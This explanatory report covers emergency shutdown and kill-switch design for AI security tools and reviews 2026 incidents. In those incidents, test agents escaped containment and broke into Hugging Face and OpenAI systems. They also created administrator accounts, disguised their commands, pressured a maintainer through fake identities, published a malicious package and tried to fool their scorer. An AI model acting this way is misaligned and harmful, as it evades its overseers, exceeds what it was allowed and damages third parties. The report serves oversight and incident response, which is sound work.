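# Emergency lockdown and kill-switch procedures for AI tools used in security operations

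## What has to stop when an AI security tool is shut down?

Security operations means detecting, investigating and containing attacks on an organisation's computers, and testing its defences before an attacker does. AI tools now do part of this work. Some only help an analyst read faster. Others make changes, such as cutting a laptop off from the network or locking a user out, or break into a system to show that it is vulnerable.

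Any of these tools may need to be shut down quickly, because it has made a serious mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. *Kill switch* is the popular name for any mechanism that lets people or monitoring software halt an AI tool immediately, without its cooperation. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the image of a single switch is misleading, because many parties share control of a modern AI system and activity stopped at one point may keep running elsewhere. How much could be left running depends first on what the tool can do.

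### Three kinds of tool

The mildest kind of tool reads and summarises. One example is Security Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's Defender software. Microsoft says it summarises incidents, answers follow-up questions, analyses suspicious scripts and writes search queries, but "doesn't replace analyst judgment". Because the analyst still decides what to do, turning the assistant off slows the analyst down and has little other effect. Microsoft has also been extending Security Copilot with agents, so the product's name alone doesn't show which kind of tool is in use.

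An *agent* is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands. In security work, an agent can isolate a machine, disable an account or block traffic. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had agents helping to defend it in July 2026, when AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into its infrastructure. In an announcement quoted by Perez, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity. This is good evidence that defensive agents were at work in a real intrusion, but weak evidence of how much they did alone, because the phrase doesn't specify which steps the agents took and which the staff took.

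The third kind looks for weaknesses or runs attack tests. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic began working with roughly fifty partner organisations in April 2026, and in June it gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Perez describes the model as good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be valuable to defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands.

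### Why a security tool is a special case

A tool used to contain attacks needs high privileges because it must be able to override ordinary users and sometimes administrators. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission and nothing checks whether the insider was authorized to give the order.

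OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, offers three measures for assessing an agent. The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can access, change or contact. The *blast radius* is the harm still possible after accounting for all enforced controls. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another person or system has to make an independent decision. An agent that can isolate any of a company's 5,000 machines, under an enforced limit of ten an hour, has a reachable surface of all 5,000. Its blast radius is much smaller, although the ten may include the machines that handle everyone's logins. Instructing the model to be careful does not reduce the blast radius, because nothing enforces the instruction.

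The normal work of these tools also looks like an attack. A containment agent disables accounts and cuts machines off from the network, as an intruder trying to paralyse a company would. An agent that tests defences uses the same techniques as an intruder. These actions are legitimate only if somebody authorised them for that target and purpose, and a valid password does not prove that anyone did. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection, and that a compromised agent can disable defences while it seems to function normally.

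Stopping an agent can also do harm. A company that suspends its containment agent loses defensive cover, possibly during the intrusion that made people doubt the agent. This is more serious than suspending an invoicing agent, which delays some bill payments.

The joint guidance advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can lock out the finance department does not seem to qualify. For cyber defence, GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency wants humans to approve high-impact actions, and wants agents to gain autonomy only as confidence in them grows. An organisation that lets an agent contain attacks unsupervised is going against both pieces of advice, and it needs a shutdown procedure in place before it does so.

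### One agent, taken apart

Suppose an agent watches for stolen passwords. At 02:10 it flags an employee's account as being used by an attacker, disables the account and isolates the employee's laptop. It starts a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower task, to search the mail server for traces of the attacker, and schedules a job to reset the employee's remaining passwords at 02:30. At 02:15 the duty officer realizes the employee is only travelling and wants to stop the agent.

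| Part | Its role here | What survives if only this part stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the alert and proposes each step | Every step already passed on to other software, including the 02:30 job |
| Harness: the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment | Carries out the proposals and returns the results | A sub-agent running elsewhere, the 02:30 job, and all credentials already issued |
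| Tools | Disable accounts, isolate machines, search mail | The other tools, one of which may be able to produce the same effect |
| Credentials: the keys, passwords and tokens that prove the agent's identity | Open the directory and the mail server to the agent | Work that a service has already accepted, and other credentials obtained with the first |
| Sessions: continuing authenticated connections | Keep the agent logged in | The credential, with which the agent can log in again |
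| Sub-agents | Search the mail server | The parent agent, which can start another |
| Queued jobs | Reset passwords at 02:30 | The agent, which can queue more |
| Completed effects | The disabled account and the isolated laptop | There is nothing left to stop; both stay as they are until someone reverses them |

The model is a poor place to put the kill switch, though it is the part people think of first. Perez points out that a model emits a request, which becomes an action only when a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account, or severing a connection will halt it whatever the model produces.

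Conventional software can also fail to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, using small programs with no AI model. In at least one ordinary configuration of each framework, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person to approve an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch that requested approval, and a parallel action went ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did.

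These programs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Khan found that on more natural customer-service tasks, models tend to make their changes one at a time, so the gap has no effect, but a duty officer at 02:15 cannot assume that a model will work that way.

Some kits offer no full stop. According to the comparison in *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel tasks one by one but has no command to cancel them all. Under its specification, cancellation is attempted but not guaranteed to succeed.

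### Stopping execution and revoking authority

OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, and responders need both. The rest of a shutdown procedure depends on this distinction. Stopping execution ends the running work, while revoking authority invalidates the credentials and sessions behind that work before they expire.

If the duty officer only stops execution, the agent's process ends but its credentials remain valid. A service that already holds a token can keep using it, as can a thief who has copied it or a supervising program that restarts the agent. If the officer only revokes authority, the agent cannot open anything new, but work already underway continues. The mail server may finish a search it accepted a minute ago, and a script on a machine the agent has already entered may need no further permission. OpenAI also warns that refusing to issue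 new credentials does not revoke the old ones, so responders have to account for tokens that remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

The guide gives advice without measurements and comes from a company that sells agents, but its reasoning holds up. If anything, it understates the problem, since an organisation can do both things and still fail. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs an example in which a remote worker program serves two separate authorisations, A and B. Work under A places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then shuts down A, receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect.

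Deleting the worker would close the gap but also destroy the legitimate work under B. Zhu and Wang instead propose a *fence*, in which each service that could complete an effect starts refusing anything that depends on authorisation A, and the operator accounts for every message still in transit between services. In their tests, an already scheduled effect went through after cancellation alone and after the authorisation was retired without a fence. With the fence in place, the services rejected it. The researchers used their own test suite and no outside providers, so the tests demonstrate the logic but give little indication of how a commercial cloud service would behave.

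The goal is *quiescence*, which means that no work descended from the stopped task is still running or able to start. This is a demanding standard, but meeting it doesn't reverse what the tool has already done, so the employee in the example is still locked out.

### What factories settled long ago

Articles on AI kill switches, including TechTarget's, often begin with the red button on a factory floor. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out for robot arms. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

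The stop categories carry over to agents fairly well if an agent's authority is treated like a machine's power. Killing the process and revoking all its credentials at the same moment resembles category 0, and may leave a change half made. Letting the agent finish its current change and then revoking all its authority resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with its credentials intact resembles category 2, and an organisation that stops the agent but forgets to revoke its credentials ends up in the same state. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's summary of the rules, category 2 must not be used as a shutdown in the event of danger.

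Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* explains that a factory machine's stop must take priority over any command to start, and that resetting it must not itself create a hazard. Both rules are worth applying to AI agents, which means that no automatic restart may override the stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* notes that regulators class the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", a backup to the primary means of reducing risk. For an agent, the primary means is narrow privileges. The comparison with machines is limited, because an engineer can find and cut a machine's power supply, whereas an agent's authority is spread across all its credentials, sessions and queued jobs.

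### The ladder of measures

Operators have to choose how much to stop as well as how abruptly to stop it. TechTarget finds no overarching design standard for AI kill switches, and vendors use their own names for the steps. The measures below are in rough order of how much of the defence they remove.

1. **Read-only mode.** The agent keeps reading alerts and proposing steps, and loses every power to change anything. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preparing such cuts in advance, through rules that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Read-only is not harmless, however. An agent that can read confidential files and still send data out can leak them, and nobody can undo a disclosure.
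2. **Suspension of one tool.** A *suspension* is a reversible halt. Here the agent loses, say, the power to disable accounts and can still isolate machines. OpenAI asks for an emergency path of exactly this sort for every risky capability. Responders have to check what the remaining tools can do in combination, since a command line with open network access can get round a good many blocks.
3. **Suspension of one agent.** All its tasks, sub-agents and sessions end, and it receives no new credentials.
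4. **Suspension of the fleet.** Every agent that shares the suspect component stops, whether that component is a model, a harness update or a connector.
5. **Lockdown.** The organisation halts the tool, revokes its access, and blocks both its relaunch and its network connections.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority, because that preserves useful work, and TechTarget likewise warns against a global stop for a small fault. This advice matters more for a security tool, because each broader measure weakens the defence further. But if nobody knows which part is at fault, choosing a narrow measure is a guess. Zhu and Wang's protocol returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and a timeout cannot change that result to a success. Uncertainty about what the agent can still reach is likewise a reason for the duty officer to take a broader measure.

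In the 02:15 example, a limited shutdown is enough. The agent made a mistake about a traveller, so the officer can put it into read-only mode, end the mail search, cancel the 02:30 job and restore the account and laptop by hand. If the officer had found that the agent was following instructions an attacker had planted in an email, read-only mode would still let the attacker use the agent to read the company's mail. The officer would have to shut the agent down completely and revoke its credentials, then do the same for any other agent that had read the email.

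## What happened in 2026 when agents in cyber tests had to be stopped?

In July 2026, three organisations halted tests in which AI agents had attacked real computers: the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI had to halt another run in September. The responders had a harder time than the duty officer in the 02:15 example, who had one agent to stop and already knew what it had done wrong.

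Most of these agents were taking *evaluations*, tests that measure what a model can do, and the testers had switched off filters that would normally block hacking. None of the agents was defending a company. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the organisations that ran the tests, so it can't be used to estimate how often a containment agent in an ordinary company will go wrong. OpenAI reports that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the harness and instructions that customers get, but it ran that comparison itself, after the incident.

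The cases are better evidence about how people behave. An agent in a test is about the easiest kind to stop, because no company loses its defences when the test ends. Staff who hesitate to stop a test agent will probably hesitate longer to stop a tool that is holding off an intruder.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and then to get onto the internet.

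OpenAI's technical report describes the response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigated on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI. The dates below are OpenAI's.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
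| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | About a month after the first sighting |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take Artifactory offline and revoke the agents' credentials | 8 days after the June alert |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | 2 days after Artifactory went offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Within about a day of the restart |
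| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first data from Hugging Face's production systems; the intrusion lasts until 13 July | 3 days after they reached the internet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days after it began |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 8 days after the intrusion began |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
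| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs | 4 days after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | 2 days after the alert |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a leftover version of the research model | 10 days after the first stop |

OpenAI took 22 days to stop the runs, counting from the June alert. All three alerts fell on a weekend, and the last came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The timing may be a coincidence, but the fewest people tend to be on duty at such times.

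The agents did considerable harm during the five and a half hours on 19 July. By 14:43 they had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for its monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine that Artifactory ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed the test's challenge.

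OpenAI gives two dates for the first containment. In its table of events, responders began stopping runs on the evening of 19 July, but in its introduction OpenAI dates the "initial containment measures" to 20 July. The dates are consistent if OpenAI did not count stopping the runs as containment, which would make some sense, because responders were still revoking the agents' authority hours later. The administrator account from 16:48 lasted until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after the stop began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages.

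By 23 July, staff had reported every workload on that family of research models shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version, which was seeing little traffic. OpenAI is now building a company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by type, which suggests that responders lacked an adequate one in July.

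### A warning that responders understood

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a sweep of network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Once the responders knew that the alarm came from a hacking test, it seemed to have an innocent explanation. But they should have checked what the agents were attacking, because OpenAI had authorised attacks on the test's targets, not on Artifactory. The agents had held administrator rights over the service since the evening before, and two days later they were running their own commands on it.

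Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate with each other through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Ending one run would not have removed it from the model. But OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping the run, and doing so would have given somebody a reason to ask what the agents were doing there.

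### Two days offline

On 5 July, responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes that the agents had exploited and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to the developer of Artifactory on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

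Those measures all repaired or protected the service, but the agents and their tasks came back largely unchanged. According to Wijk and colleagues, the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the way the instructions demand, and impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also trained the research model's agents during the weeks when the first message board was open. Wiping the server erased the old messages, but the agents built a new board.

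Agents reached the internet soon after the restart. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI's table shows agents on the internet at 00:06, about three hours later. The responders had fixed one flaw in Artifactory, but the agents found another that nobody knew about. Because these agents are good at finding unknown flaws, repairing a known one is a weak reason to restart them.

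### What the leaders did not know

According to OpenAI, at the time of the restart, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, more than a week before the restart.

This failure would have done damage even if everyone had judged the evidence well. Someone who had heard only about the 5 July outage would have seen a vulnerable server, and patching it would have been reasonable. If they had also heard that the agents were pooling stolen credentials and techniques, they would have had to ask whether the agents should run at all.

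OpenAI missed the connection a second time when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect that the intrusion came from its own test. It made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

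OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since installed software that monitors the models' written reasoning, and says this would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert in June would also have gone to people who had already seen the evidence and let the run continue.

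### What the outside investigators add

Wijk and colleagues can't determine whether OpenAI's response timeline is right, because OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, which matches the transcripts because virtually all of them date from 7 July or later. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators found no important omission that the text didn't explain.

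About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's chief coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was and did not check how the transcripts ended.

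Whatever made the coordinators disappear, it can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. The disappearances also did not end the attack. According to OpenAI's table, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the coordinators began to disappear. Surviving agents could read what the others had posted and continue.

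Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and asked Modal, a hosting company, to shut them out of a customer's computing environment that they had been using as a base. The agents lost their access but kept running. One mistook the error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told the board that a token had stopped working. OpenAI's tests continued until 19 July, and by then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. That day, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage.

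The two accounts give different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters to anyone planning a restart, because hiding the answers would remove one incentive, but agents trying to understand the scorer might still attack any system they thought could reveal how it worked.

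Responders should also be careful with the logs. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had disguised which command it was running. All the cases they found were small trials, and they admit they could have missed better disguises. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading.

### An hour at the AI Security Institute

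AISI's stop on 28 July was much faster. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs, and had deliberately given them internet access. That morning its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

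According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

AISI stopped everything after confirming one unsanctioned action. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single effort in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer of the project to accept its code, which the maintainer refused to do. If AISI had waited for the full count before stopping the agents, they would have had days more to act.

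AISI finished in less than a fifth of the time OpenAI took to begin, though the comparison is not quite fair. AISI had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents earlier in the month. AISI was also luckier with its alert, which pointed to an action that was clearly not part of the test.

AISI was slower to notice the unsanctioned activity, which had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test. One agent had meanwhile left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. Ending a run does not remove material from someone else's servers, so AISI had to work with GitHub to take it down.

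### Anthropic stops before it is sure

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, rather than an internal alarm, prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July. That same day, staff found transcripts in which a Claude model may have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations. It identified three real intrusions the next day.

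The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, four days after the stop. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

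Stopping on suspicion alone was the right decision and, with no emergency under way, had fairly minor downsides. But it came late, at least twelve weeks after the earliest intrusions in April. In another case, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. An organisation that found and ended its runs within an hour would be acting quickly, but that would still leave plenty of time for software to spread.

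One of the three models stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, but another, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Anthropic is rightly cautious about inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic also took longer to restart its tests than OpenAI had in early July. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. External ones, which outside partners run on unreleased models, had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared, so that pause lasted at most 39 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners had to commit to similar monitoring, to checking before every test that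 the environment was sealed, and to confirming that each task was solvable.

Those conditions are stronger than a patch because they account for escape routes that nobody has found yet. Anthropic also didn't restart everything at once. It had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still awaiting human review. But human review can fail. With earlier training monitors, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had done in June.

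### The automatic stop that did not happen

By September OpenAI had more monitoring in place. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* relays OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September. OpenAI believed it had cut off a training run from the live internet, but an agent in the run found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not then stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

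The true delay was longer, because that count leaves out the time between the agent's first attempt and the reviewer's response. In August OpenAI had said it expected paged staff to pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes, but this alert may not have fallen under that rule.

OpenAI's wider reaction was far more cautious than in July, when it had restarted its cyber tests two days after taking one server offline. This time it stopped the affected run, decided not to resume training that model, and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others.

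TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the episode a failed kill switch in its headline. That description fits the automatic stop, which failed, but the manual stop worked. According to Business Standard, the failure also confused people about whether the run should have stopped at all. A reviewer who expects software to halt anything dangerous can easily assume that the software has cleared a run that is still going.

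## Which findings should trigger an emergency stop?

A shutdown procedure needs a written list of findings that justify a stop. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compares a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". On 20 September, OpenAI's staff were confused about whether a run should have stopped, and a better switch would not have resolved their confusion.

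There is no agreed list of findings that should trigger an emergency stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. The study covers potentially catastrophic failures, but a company with one misbehaving containment agent probably has no clear thresholds to follow either. Some laws define a "serious incident", mainly to determine what a company must report.

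OpenAI's guide for heads of security advises responders to base an incident's severity on the blast radius and the completed effect, which means asking what has changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed. By that measure, an agent that tried to steal a password and failed is a less severe incident than one that isolated the payroll server by mistake. But severity is a poor guide to urgency. If an agent has deleted a database and gone idle, the incident is severe, yet stopping the agent can only prevent what it would have done next.

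### Harm by the tool, or danger found by the tool

An alarming message from an AI security tool can mean that the tool itself is causing harm or that it has found a danger elsewhere. Harm caused by the tool is always a reason to stop it, though stopping it would sometimes do more harm. If the tool has found an intruder on the mail server, responders should isolate the mail server and normally keep the tool running, because the company especially needs it during an intrusion.

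When a finding or the tool's integrity is in doubt, a responder should confirm the finding before taking a drastic step. An attacker who controls a containment agent could make it report a healthy server as infected, leading the defenders to take the server offline. The responder should look for the same evidence somewhere the tool cannot write, such as network records kept by separate software. If the evidence is there, the responder can isolate the server and leave the tool running. If it is missing, the tool should go into read-only mode until somebody knows why.

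A threat that seems to come from outside sometimes turns out to be the company's own AI tool. In July, OpenAI first asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, and found evidence implicating its own agents only three days later. OpenAI reports that, besides the stolen credentials, both investigations had found the same outside storage account, and that Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. A company whose agents can carry out attacks should compare the accounts and addresses in any intrusion report with those of its own agents before it concludes that the source is external.

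### Thresholds for three kinds of harm

The figures in this table are examples for a containment agent at a medium-sized company, and each organisation has to set its own.

| Harm caused by the tool | Signals | Example threshold | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | Unusual cloud spending; a blocked payment system; lost sales | $10,000 of spending in an hour, or a payment system blocked for five minutes | Software suspends the tool's power to make changes, and staff restore what it blocked |
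| Infrastructure compromise | A new administrator account; use of a credential that nobody issued to the tool; contact with a forbidden destination | One confirmed event outside the tool's authorised targets | Lockdown |
| Threat to life | A change to equipment that keeps people safe; staff reporting that such equipment has failed | Any credible signal | Staff put the site into the safe state that its own experts chose in advance |

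#### Financial loss

Financial loss is the easiest harm to measure, but measuring it has no effect unless software acts on the result. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the broker Knight Capital ran into this problem in 2012, with conventional trading software rather than AI.

Knight had eight servers that sent share orders to the market, and in late July a technician forgot to copy new code to one of them. The old code on that server no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so on 1 August it kept sending orders that the market had already filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

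In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew fast enough that morning, on average, to pass $2 million in about a second. Only an automatic stop could have worked at that speed, and Knight already had one for some strategies in another part of the firm.

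The SEC found that Knight also had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents, and concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, the staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. If Knight had disconnected the servers before diagnosing them, that mistake would have done no further damage.

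Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of such systems.

A containment agent is more likely to cost a company money indirectly, by isolating the server that takes customers' payments or by repeating an expensive search all night. Finance staff may not see the loss until the next day, so it is better to base the emergency-stop limit on something software can count immediately, such as minutes of blocked payments, and to suspend the agent automatically when the count reaches that limit.

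#### Infrastructure compromise

OpenAI's July incident provides a good list of signals that defenders can look for without knowing the model's reasoning. On 19 July, accounts associated with Artifactory triggered an alert by making unusual calls to an identity service. The same day, according to OpenAI, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of the machine they were running on. They then gained administrator rights over a whole cluster and set up cloud services that could have exposed internal systems to the internet. From 9 July, an agent had also been trying to place its own software in Artifactory's store under a trusted name. It succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the software.

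One confirmed event should be enough to trigger an emergency stop, because an agent can use the access it has to gain more. The agents had obtained the key Artifactory used to sign its credentials, so they could create a new administrator credential whenever they needed one. Waiting for a second event gives the agent time to do the same. Suspending a single tool is also too little at this point, since nobody yet knows what else the agent can reach.

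The words "outside the tool's authorised targets" matter most for tools designed to attack. A tool that is meant to break into practice servers has still caused a compromise if it breaks into the server that supplies its software. OpenAI's on-call staff missed this distinction on 27 June.

#### Threat to life

When an AI tool can endanger people, the trigger for an emergency stop has to be a credible sign that the tool has affected something that keeps them safe. If a hospital's containment agent isolated a server that sends dosing instructions to infusion pumps, patients would be at risk even if the hospital lost no income, so a money threshold would miss the danger. Any such threshold would also imply that harm to patients is tolerable below it, and no later payment reverses a death.

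The right response to that sign depends on the site. In the hospital, halting the agent leaves the server isolated, so the urgent step is to reconnect the server or have nurses set the doses by hand. In a chemical plant, stopping an agent halfway through a firewall change could cut operators off from a running process. It may be safer to let the agent finish that change and then remove its authority, like a category 1 stop on a factory machine. If an agent has interfered with electronic doors, an office should probably unlock them, but a secure psychiatric ward may need to keep them locked and send staff.

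A duty officer in the security team can't be expected to work out the safe state at night, so engineers or clinicians have to choose it beforehand and write it into the procedure. Giving the agent no access to such equipment is better protection.

### When the alert may be false

Many alerts will be doubtful, and staff must then decide whether to stop the tool before they check or check while it runs. Three quantities settle the matter where the harm has a price:

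- *p* is the chance that the alert is real.
- *L* is the further harm the tool would do during the check if the alert is real.
- *C* is the cost of having the tool off during the check.

If staff let the tool run while they check, they should expect to lose *p × L* on average. If they stop it first, they lose *C* whether the alert is real or false. Once the check is over, both choices lead to the same place, with a harmful tool off and a harmless one on. So staff should stop first if

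*p × L > C*, which is the same as *p > C / L*.

Suppose a tool would lose the company $20,000 a minute if the alert is real, the check takes 30 minutes, and stopping the tool causes an outage that costs $50,000. The possible loss *L* is $600,000, and the outage would cost about 8.3 per cent of that. Staff should therefore stop the tool unless they are about 92 per cent sure that the alarm is false, which means they will sometimes stop it for alarms that are probably false.

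The answer moves a good deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Harm a stop would prevent | Cost of stopping | Stop first if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $600,000 | $50,000 | 8.3% |
| The stop takes five minutes to work | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| Read-only mode is enough | $600,000 | $10,000 | 1.7% |
| An intruder is active, so the outage costs more | $600,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
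| The tool may also leak records, a permanent harm valued at $5 million | $5,600,000 | $50,000 | 0.9% |

#### Irreversible harm

A company can value a reversible harm by the cost of repairing it. A leak of medical records can't be repaired, so *L* has to include the lasting damage, and the threshold falls below one per cent. Even that may be too high, because the rule treats a one per cent chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50,000. That is reasonable for a company that could absorb a $5 million loss, but a company that would go bankrupt should stop on weaker evidence.

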